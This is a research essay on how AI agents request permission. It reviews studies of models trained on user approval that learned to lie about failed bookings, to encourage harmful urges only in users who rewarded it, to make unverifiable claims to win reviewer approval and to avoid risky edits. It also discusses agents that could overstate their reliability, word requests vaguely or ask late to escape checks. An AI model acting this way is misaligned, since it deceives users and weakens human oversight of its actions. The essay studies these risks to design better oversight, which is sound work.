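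The story results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded right. When they restored the stories, used a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign that the model was gaming its reward disappeared. The sign did not return when they removed the restored text but kept the other changes, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

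They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly ordinary training encourages models to do so. Their criticism also matters for permission requests, because a person who sees only an agent's description of a command is much like a reward model that was not given the story.

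Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one exercise, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, the model acted as a therapist to users who described harmful urges, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging those urges. It learned to recognise and encourage those users while behaving properly with everyone else. If an agent learned to word requests misleadingly only for users who approve carelessly, a company looking at average behaviour could easily miss it.

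Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned records of people persuading one another into training environments based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. Reinforcement learning in these environments made even small models significantly more persuasive. The models were trained to persuade, so the result doesn't show that a model rewarded only for finishing tasks would learn to do so.

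Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one model ask another to approve a data practice that broke a privacy policy, code with a security flaw or a report that departed from its registered method. The second model checked the request against a reference document. Telling the first model to use deception raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, persuasion by 19 and threats by 6. Part of each increase comes from extra attempts, because a model told to use one of these tactics could send up to four messages, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

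The instructions for persuasion forbade making things up, yet 57% of those runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of the comparison runs. Some of the successful arguments in the code reviews could not be checked. The first model made claims it had no way of verifying about how the code would run in practice, such as which traffic would reach it, and the reviewer repeated them as fact. This is a warning for companies that replace people with automatic reviewers, particularly if the reviewer reads the agent's own explanation. But the models were told to influence the reviewer, so the experiment measures what they can do when instructed, and human reviewers might respond differently.

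The closest case from a deployed product is Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on the responses of real users. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and a bad edit could lower it. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

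A reward has changed how often a deployed agent asks its users questions. But Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid acting, whereas the agent in the worked model asks permission so that it can act. No published study appears to have observed a deployed agent choosing its wording to win permission. A company could check whether successive versions of a model describe the same commands in vaguer or more reassuring terms, especially the commands that people tend to refuse.

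### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to leave approval out of the reward, but that is hard to do. Removing a bonus for approvals doesn't help if the agent is still rewarded for finishing tasks and can't finish them without a yes. A company could discard every task in which the user refused, so that a refusal neither raises nor lowers the reward. Cursor once did something similar with broken tool calls (commands to a tool that don't work), and its Composer model learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. An agent whose refused tasks were discarded could similarly learn to provoke refusals on hard tasks. Cursor fixed its problem by counting broken tool calls as failures, but counting refusals as failures would again reward the agent for getting a yes.

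Everitt and colleagues also suggest cutting the path in their recommender system by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. For permission, a separate model could predict whether a fully informed user would approve the action. The prediction would have to be based on the action itself, without the agent's message as an input, or the message would affect the reward again. The agent would still be rewarded for proposing actions that people want. But its training would be only as good as the predictor, and it could learn to propose actions that the predictor wrongly rates as acceptable.

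A company could instead keep the reward for finished tasks and add one for accurate requests. Suppose an agent gains 1 by getting an unwanted action approved under a false label, and the company checks 5% of requests. The penalty for a false label then has to be more than 20 to outweigh that gain on average. With a penalty that large, the agent may learn to mark everything "needs care", which is as uninformative as marking everything "routine", so the company has to penalise needless warnings too. It also has to pay for checks by people who know what the commands do.

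Such checks can also replace one problem with a less visible one. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. A check for false statements would also have missed the unverifiable claims in the code reviews.

Training for honesty in general doesn't require checking each request, but it had little effect in the same experiments. When Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, making them up to 75% of the training data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in the therapy exercise barely declined. But its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language improved, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the training had worked. This was a small model from 2024, and newer methods may do better. Honesty training would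 also have to cover what a request leaves out, because in the worked model "routine" isn't strictly a lie to a user who knows that it means a 10% chance of trouble.

If separate software writes the request, the agent can't choose the wording, whatever its training has taught it. The user then loses the agent's explanation, since software can record that a command deletes a folder but usually not why the task requires it. The agent also still controls everything except the wording, so it can put the deletion inside a script, ask late or place an unwanted action among several wanted ones.

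### When the agent also gains from a refusal

The worked model assumes that the agent gains from any approval. A critic could reply that nobody wants to sell such an agent, and that a well-trained assistant loses something when a user approves an action they will regret. Suppose the agent still gains 1 point from an approved action that the user wants but loses 1 from one that the user doesn't want. The agent now loses a point if it gets an unwanted action approved by labelling it "routine", so its best policy is to label everything accurately. The agent's loss can be smaller than the user's, which is nine points in the example, as long as the agent prefers a refusal to having an unwanted action approved.

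This is a good reply when the agent knows which actions are unwanted. When it is unsure, the difference in stakes matters again. An agent that gains 1 or loses 1 does better with a yes whenever the chance that the action is unwanted is below 50%, while the user wants to refuse anything above 10%. Between 10% and 50%, the agent still gains from sounding more confident than it is, and the user most needs an accurate description.

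The reply also assumes that the reward counts the harm. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better. They also report that Composer's reward favored asking even when users would have preferred an edit. A reward for finishing tasks could have a similar fault when the agent asks for permission, because a finished task counts immediately, while the damage from a bad approval may appear weeks later or never be traced to the approval.

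Refusals are even harder to score. A refused action doesn't run, so the company usually doesn't find out whether the refusal was right. To reward an agent for being correctly refused, the company has to pay people to judge the refused requests, or train on test requests whose right answers it already knows.

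## What to show: an experiment with four versions of the same request

Even if separate software writes a permission request, someone has to decide what the request should include. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions on cases like the one with the auditor and `report.csv`. In that case, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals. Sending the file would break that restriction because the agent had copied raw invoice rows into it several steps earlier.

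Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to someone the user has ruled out, is visible in the action itself. Two-thirds of the harmful requests in their experiment were cumulative, and displaying the recipient's name more prominently would not help a reviewer recognise those.

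### The four interfaces

The simplest interface showed a short description of the action, as many current products do. Another added the exact arguments, meaning the tool, file and recipient the agent was about to use. A third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The last interface contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of the action. It showed the user's restriction word for word at the top and, directly above the buttons, a statement that the attachment had come from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the recorded steps behind the statement. The interface didn't indicate whether the action broke the restriction, because people using the log weren't told that either.

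In a real product, a monitor would write this statement from recorded tool calls, without reading the agent's account of its own work. Whenever the agent writes a file *z′* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z_k*, the monitor updates the file's ancestry *L*, the set of sources it may contain:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z_k*)

The new file inherits the ancestry of every input, even if the agent used only part of it. This keeps the monitor from losing track of sensitive data, but it also means that a harmless file of totals descends from the raw invoice rows, just as a copy of those rows does. To tell the two files apart, the reviewer needs the record of whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

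### What people approved

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each interface. After two practice rounds, each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
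|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence, linked to evidence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell by 27 out of 120 between the short description and the log. But the log added both the restriction and the history, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A reminder of the person's own restriction might account for much of the gain, and it would be far easier to build than a full record of the agent's work.

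The benefit of stating the consequence instead of showing the log is much less certain. There were ten fewer harmful approvals with the stated consequence, or half a decision per person. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced the rate of harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Stating the consequence could therefore be much better than showing the log, or no better. They describe the analysis as exploratory because they did not register it in advance, and they don't report whether they assigned people to interfaces at random.

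The clearest difference between these two interfaces is that people decided about five seconds faster with the stated consequence, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. Both interfaces were much more tiring than the short description, with workload scores of 43 and 44 against 27. Stating the consequence made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files.

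Refusals of legitimate requests look like a small problem in the table because half of the requests were harmful. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people approved each kind at the same rates as in the experiment, the short description would lead them to approve 5.5 harmful requests and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. With the stated consequence, they would approve 2.4 harmful requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. Stating the consequence would therefore prevent about three harmful actions but add 58 needless refusals and nearly five hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments or for files leaving the company, but might not be for running tests.

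This also makes overall accuracy a misleading way to compare the interfaces. In the experiment, people were right 80.8% of the time with the stated consequence and 68.3% with the short description. But in the example with 10 harmful requests in 1,000, they would be right about 86% of the time with the stated consequence and about 91% with the short description, because a leaked file and a needless refusal count equally as errors.

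Finally, the participants never saw a wrong statement, but a real monitor would sometimes produce one. In a separate test without participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to decide on the other six. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with complete records but only 51 with incomplete ones. People who have learned to rely on the statement may stop checking the steps behind it, and Hossain and colleagues propose testing this with deliberately wrong summaries.

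### When the exact command is uninformative

Adding the exact arguments reduced harmful approvals in this experiment, but a person may learn very little from a coding agent's exact command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on reports of file damage, leaks and security flaws, and some of the commands in those reports were too long to follow. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The permission request showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and then searched the result. A before-and-after view would have made it obvious that only one word changed.

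These reports can't show how often uninformative requests cause harm, because people tend to publish the cases that went wrong. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval and never saw a request, so no description would have helped.

A short, familiar command can be just as uninformative. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which an agent proposes after a user asks it to remove old build files and recompile. The `make` program follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile, and `clean` is only the name of one set of those instructions. In one project `clean` deletes the `build` folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. The request is identical in both, and "cleans the project and rebuilds it" accurately describes either. A log of the agent's earlier steps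 wouldn't help unless the agent had opened the Makefile.

The proposed remedy is to run the command before asking for permission. The software takes a snapshot of an isolated workspace, cuts off its network access, runs the command and records which files it changed, which credentials it read and which connections it attempted. A reviewer gets a short report of these effects. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay; otherwise the software restores the snapshot.

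The reviewers in these tests were language models. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave them 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and in the other the tool was harmless. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With it, the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

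They also had a model predict the effects by reading the command and the files it referred to. With predictions instead of observed effects, slightly fewer dangerous tasks ended in damage (3.9%, against 7.8%), but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. It refused too much because the predictions left it unsure. A person with the same uncertainty might approve too much, particularly after hundreds of harmless requests.

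Nobody seems to have tested such reports on people, though they are probably short enough to read. In another set of tasks, half the reports were under about 900 characters, compared with about 60,000 for the raw record. A list of changed files would also address some of what practitioners cared about in the study by Salerno and colleagues, such as whether an action matched what they wanted. The method works only for effects that stay inside the workspace, since restoring a snapshot can't undo sending an email.

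Some indirect evidence suggests that people pay more attention when they have something concrete to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who inspected diffs, which show the lines that changed, were less likely to approve certain sensitive actions, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review. But careful people may both inspect diffs and review such actions closely. Reviewing code carefully in general made no clear difference, as 61% of careful code reviewers often approved at least one kind of action without close review, against 67% of the others.

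### When the agent's explanation helps

A list of a command's effects leaves out the agent's reason for running it. Agents can supply that reason, and some products also explain the command itself. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a shortcut, Ctrl+E, that explains a command and its risk before it runs. Research on AI advice suggests that such explanations can improve or worsen decisions, depending on whether they make the advice easier to check.

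In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had about 1,600 people judge whether book and beer reviews were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI system with about the same accuracy as the participants recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the AI.

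The AI's recommendations improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it significantly further. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the losses on its mistakes roughly cancelled the gains on its correct answers. Accepting a wrong answer from an AI is called overreliance. For someone reviewing an agent's request, it means approving a harmful action because the reason sounded good.

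Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested one. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. If the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

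The drawn route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. The same route written out as "left, up, right" did not help, because people had to trace it themselves. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about effort.

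These experiments can be reconciled because an explanation helps when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to check and any mistake is visible in it. Vasconcelos and colleagues guaranteed the last condition, because every wrong route visibly broke a rule. An agent's reason for running a command may not reveal a mistake. For example, an agent could write "This removes old build files" even if the Makefile also deletes the source code. If the explanation quotes the Makefile line that deletes the files, a developer can check it in a few seconds.

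The agent may also be wrong about what its command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 207 cases of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent that doesn't notice damage it has caused is unlikely to warn about it beforehand, even if it has no incentive to mislead.

Newer work on agents has found that a well-organised explanation can increase confidence more than accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the finished work of a web-browsing agent. They built an interface that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Each item linked to screenshots. Twelve people tried both this interface and the older one, which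 listed every step.

When people correctly spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271. Their overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, a difference that means little with 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The ticks may have contributed, because the interface showed one whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent was wrong.

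In an earlier round of the same research, people who accepted wrong answers often did so because the agent's steps had looked reasonable. Participants judged only 39% of wrong answers correctly when they saw a flowchart of the steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. A permission request that explains the agent's plan could mislead people in the same way, and people usually spend far less time on such a request than participants spent on each answer.

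### Wording that experiments have yet to test

All of these studies vary how much people see or how it is arranged. It is hard to find experiments that vary whether an agent's request sounds urgent, recommends an answer or plays down a risk. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of missing information, because its shorter requests left out the restriction and the history. But it did not test a request that mentions a minor risk and omits a serious one, which might mislead people more than a request that mentions no risks.

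Other studies of people supervising agents have held the wording fixed or looked at a different source of pressure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used the same descriptions of 18 actions in every condition and varied which actions needed permission. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors, so the pressure came from the websites, not the agent's requests.

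Wording probably matters, since it changed how many people accepted consent dialogs, and models told to persuade got more approvals from other models. Neither result shows how large the effect would be when an agent asks a person. An experiment could show people identical actions and evidence, with and without a line such as "the release window closes in ten minutes", and measure approvals of harmful and legitimate requests separately. Some of the deadlines would have to be real, because a true deadline is information the person needs.

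## When to ask: an experiment on checkpoints in long tasks

Well-written requests can still arrive too late to be useful, or so often that people stop reading them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should stop during a long task for a person to check its work. Most of the agents they reviewed ran the whole task before showing the result.

At the experiment's checkpoints, the person judges steps the agent has already taken, whereas a permission request concerns a step it hasn't taken yet. But both stop the agent until the person answers, so somebody has to decide how often to stop it.

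### How people find an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three real agents for five tasks, such as booking travel, copying invoices into a spreadsheet and making soup in the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four.

They usually dealt with mistakes in four stages: confirm, diagnose, correct and redo. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted. If it looked wrong, they checked the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step onward.

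The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent said it had done and what it did. In the travel task, an agent listed the step "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9 selected, so anyone who read only the list would have accepted the wrong date.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. But one said that if they had to check every step, they would rather do the task themselves.

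### When an early check saves time

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a formula for the time a schedule of checks is likely to cost the user. If every step has the same costs, it is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *q_m* [*d*(*m* − *i*) + *f* + *r*(*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*T*(*i*, *j*) is the expected remaining time if the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The check takes time *c*. *P* is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, and *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* onward with the best schedule.

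The sum covers each step *m* between the two checks, and *q_m* is the chance that *m* is the first wrong step. If it is, the user inspects each step up to *m*, taking time *d* per step, and spends time *f* explaining the correction. The agent then redoes steps *m* to *j*, taking time *r* per step, and the task continues from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right. The formula omits the agent's first attempt because it takes the same time under every schedule.

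Take a task with two steps, where *c*, *d* and *r* are all 1 and each step succeeds 90% of the time. The correction time *f* can be left out, because the user has to correct each mistake whatever the schedule. Once the user has verified step one, only the last step remains:

*V*(1) = 1 + 0.1 × [1 + 1 + *V*(1)], so *V*(1) = 1.33

With a single check at the end, the first mistake may be in step one (a 10% chance) or in step two (9%):

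*T*(0, 2) = 1 + 0.1 × [1 + 2 + *V*(0)] + 0.09 × [2 + 1 + 1.33]

If this is the best schedule, *V*(0) equals *T*(0, 2), and both are 1.88. Checking first after step one costs more:

*T*(0, 1) = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × [1 + 1 + 1.88] = 2.59

If each step succeeds only half the time, *V*(1) rises to 4. The early check then costs 8, less than the 8.25 for the single check at the end. With these costs, the two schedules tie when each step succeeds about 62% of the time.

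Longer tasks follow the same logic. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each succeeded 99% of the time. If a few steps in the middle were much less reliable than the rest, the best schedule had more checks there.

### What happened when people followed the schedule

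The main study had 48 participants from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice with different content, once with checks where the model put them and once with a single check at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and each version contained one mistake, in the same place.

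With the model's checks, people took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a 13.54% reduction. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred these checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Checks along the way cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

The saving may be smaller than 13.54% in everyday use, because every task in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistakes, and in those runs extra checks only take time. Other runs would contain several mistakes, which probably favours checking earlier. As agents become more reliable, error-free runs become more common and the saving shrinks.

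The placement of the checks also seems to matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checks at random, and the best of these was only slightly slower than the model's schedule. A company that can't estimate the reliability of each step could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

### What the model leaves out

The model minimises only time, so a wrong hotel date and a deleted customer database count as equally bad if they take equally long to fix. Suppose step one of the two-step task writes a price list and step two emails it to customers. At a 90% success rate, the fastest schedule has its only check after the agent has sent the email. If sending a wrong list does harm worth more than about seven units of the user's time, checking after step one is better.

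This matters more as agents improve. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will still make a mistake in about 15% of 16-step tasks, and under the fastest schedule the user sees that mistake only when the task is over. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. If an action can't be undone, the checkpoint has to come before it, which makes the checkpoint a permission request.

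The model also assumes that people notice every mistake they are asked to look for. In the first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of the five, they saw that something was wrong but couldn't find the step that caused it. A missed mistake is especially harmful at an early checkpoint, because the model then treats all the earlier steps as correct and the user's next search starts after them.

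Checking more often could make people check less carefully. In a 12-step task where each step has a 91% chance of success, someone who checks only at the end would have an error to find 68% of the time, but someone who checks after every step would have one to find in only 9% of checks. People searching x-ray images miss more targets when targets are rare, and people checking an agent's work may miss more errors for the same reason.

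Finally, the model assumes that whoever sets the schedule has no stake in the answers. An agent that wanted fewer checks could overstate its reliability. In the two-step task, if an agent with a 50% success rate reported 90%, the user would check only at the end. They would spend 8.5 units of time instead of 8, a difference they would probably never notice, but they would lose the chance to stop the agent after step one.

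Zhou and colleagues propose estimating an agent's reliability from benchmark results, then updating the estimate as the agent succeeds or fails in use. This is safer than asking the agent how reliable it is. But if the system counts a mistake the user missed as a success, it will check less often in the places where the user misses mistakes.

### The moment in the person's own work

People in the experiment spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent, with nothing else to do. At work, someone who starts an agent may turn to another task, and a checkpoint or permission request would then interrupt them.

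Interruptions can make people worse at judging permissions. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, taught 24 people which permissions a browser extension should not have, and tested them until they got every one right. Participants then had about seven seconds to accept or reject each permission warning. They misjudged 22.9% of the warnings that appeared while they were remembering a seven-digit code, but 8.8% of those that appeared just after they had recalled it. With no code to remember, they misjudged 7.4%. These figures seem to combine wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so they don't show how often people approved unsafe permissions.

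In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues had 856 people watch and describe an online video. At one of nine moments, a message from the Chrome browser asked for permission to remove unwanted software.

| When the message appeared | Share of people who ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| On opening the first page | 44.8% |
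| On moving to another website | 46.3% |
| About to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While copying a code to another page | 87.2% |

People were most likely to respond when they were waiting for the computer. A user watching an agent work is in a similar position, so that may be a good time to ask. Someone in the middle of typing is likely to ignore the request, or to click whatever makes it go away if the agent can't continue without an answer.

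Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a general method for deciding whether a question is worth the interruption. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted help, and then chose between acting, asking and doing nothing. The expected value of each option is *p* times its value if the user wants help, plus (1 − *p*) times its value if they don't. Suppose the values are as follows:

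| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

The program should then do nothing if *p* is below 22%, act if it is above 89%, and ask in between. Now suppose the user is concentrating on something else, which lowers both values for asking by 0.2. The program should then ask only if *p* is between 44% and 67%. In some cases where it would have asked before, it should now do nothing, and in others it should act without asking.

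This may be acceptable for a calendar entry, but it would be dangerous for deleting files. One solution is to give unwanted actions a much lower score. If they score −10 instead of 0, the program acts only when there is at least about a 97% chance that the user wants the action, even when the user is busy. Another is to wait for a better moment. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) describes how to weigh the harm of delaying an alert against the disruption of interrupting.

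The wait for a good moment to interrupt can be short. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments for Interruption*, interrupted 12 people as they planned routes, edited documents and sorted email. They had used pupil size to find the points in each task that took the most and the least mental effort. In the email task, for example, the best moment was just after the person filed a message, and the worst was between selecting a message and dragging it to a folder. People took an average of 2.1 seconds to resume their work after an interruption at the best moments and 6.7 seconds after one at the worst. The best and worst moments were usually only a few seconds apart.

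*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a system that finds natural breaks in people's work and holds notifications until the next one. For a programmer, a small break might be switching from editing code to compiling it, and a large one leaving the program for a media player. The earlier *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) tested such software and found that it detected breaks reasonably well but was worse at telling large ones from small ones.

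Programmers may need longer to recover from an interruption than people sorting email. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates of 10 to 15 minutes when they are fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes when they are working on architecture or security. It also cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred a coding assistant that took account of what they were doing, against 47% for one that was always present.

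In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant offered suggestions on code quality. The developers opened 52% of the offers that came just after they committed their changes. Of the offers that came just after they declined an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. One said these offers felt like advertising. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because the assistant offered a review after a commit and an alternative solution after a declined edit.

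In earlier interviews, Kuo and colleagues learned that developers often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. Someone who refuses an agent's request could likewise mean "not now". If the only answers are yes and no, the agent may abandon an action the person wanted, or the person may say yes to keep the agent from abandoning it. A "later" button would let the person postpone the decision.

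### Asking late

Waiting for a natural break before asking can suit the person but harm the task. If the agent keeps working in the meantime, its work may come to depend on a choice that nobody has approved.

Suppose an agent repairing a login page can use either the company's existing login library or a new one. The job takes 60 minutes with either, but the developer will later spend 20 extra minutes maintaining the new library. If the agent asks at the start to use the new library, the developer should refuse and save those 20 minutes.

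Now suppose the agent asks after 50 minutes of work with the new library. Approving it means another 10 minutes of waiting and 20 of maintenance for the developer, or 30 in total. Refusing it means 10 minutes to undo the changes and 60 to do the job again, or 70 in total. The developer should now approve a library they would have refused at the start, when any drawback was reason enough. Refusing now saves time only if the maintenance would take more than 60 minutes.

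The developer is comparing only the time each choice would take from that point on, which the late request has changed. This is therefore not the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The fallacy could change the decision if maintenance took 65 minutes. Approving the library would then take 75 more minutes and rejecting it would still take 70, so a developer who approved it to avoid wasting the first 50 minutes would be making a mistake.

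Research on sunk costs suggests that some people would make it. In an experiment Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published in 1985, participants were told that a competitor had brought out a better aeroplane than the one their company was developing. Most chose to finish the project if they read that the company had already spent 90% of the budget. Few chose to spend the same remaining amount when they read nothing about earlier spending. Christopher Olivola found in 2018 that the effect also appears when somebody else paid the earlier costs, so it might extend to work done by an agent.

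Neither study involved permission requests, and it is hard to find one that tests whether people are more likely to approve an agent's actions after it has done a lot of work. High approval of late requests wouldn't prove that the earlier work influenced people, since approving such requests is often the right decision. An experiment would have to keep the remaining work and the difficulty of undoing it the same, and tell some people that the agent had spent five minutes on the task and others fifty.

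There is better evidence that late answers are less useful to the agent. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and gave it to the agent at a fixed point in the run. In one set of tasks, an agent that wasn't told the goal at the start had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts if it learned the goal a tenth of the way through. The chance fell to 50% at three-tenths and to 39% at seven-tenths, which was about the same as if the agent never learned the goal.

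Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but agents that received it nine-tenths of the way through a task did worse than agents that received none. In coding tasks, however, supplying a missing rule or limit still helped at that point.

When Gulati and colleagues let models decide when to ask questions, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through the task on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the questions were about the task, not requests for permission. But the result suggests that agents can ask late even when they have nothing to gain by waiting.

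Some late requests leave the user without a safe way to refuse. An agent might move half of a company's customer records to a new database and then ask to shut down the old one so that it can move the rest. If the user refuses, the records stay split between the two databases, and the website may work with neither. The agent should explain what state a refusal would leave things in. It would be better still to ask before moving any records, for example by getting approval for the whole plan, or to work on a copy that the user can discard.

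An agent rewarded for finishing tasks could also benefit from asking late. In the library example, it gets a no at the start and a yes after 50 minutes, even if both requests are accurate, so checking the wording wouldn't reveal a problem. But the agent may have discovered only then that it needed the library, so we can't tell much from a single late request about why it was late.

Reducing the time developers lose when they refuse would help in either case. If the developer can do other work while the agent runs, and so loses only a tenth of a minute for each minute of waiting, the maintenance needed to justify a refusal falls from 60 minutes to 15. If software also restores the old files automatically, it falls to 5. Developers seem to value this kind of protection. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were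 from developers who wanted agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

Asking as early as possible has a drawback too, because the agent may ask about something it would have found out by reading the next file. A reasonable rule is for the agent to ask once it knows it needs permission and before other work depends on the answer. If the person is busy, the agent can carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

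A company could test whether its agent follows this rule by recording when the need for permission first arose, when the agent asked, and how much work would have been lost if the user had refused. If the delay between the need and the request grew from one version of the model to the next, especially for actions that people tend to refuse, the company would have reason to check whether training was rewarding the delay.

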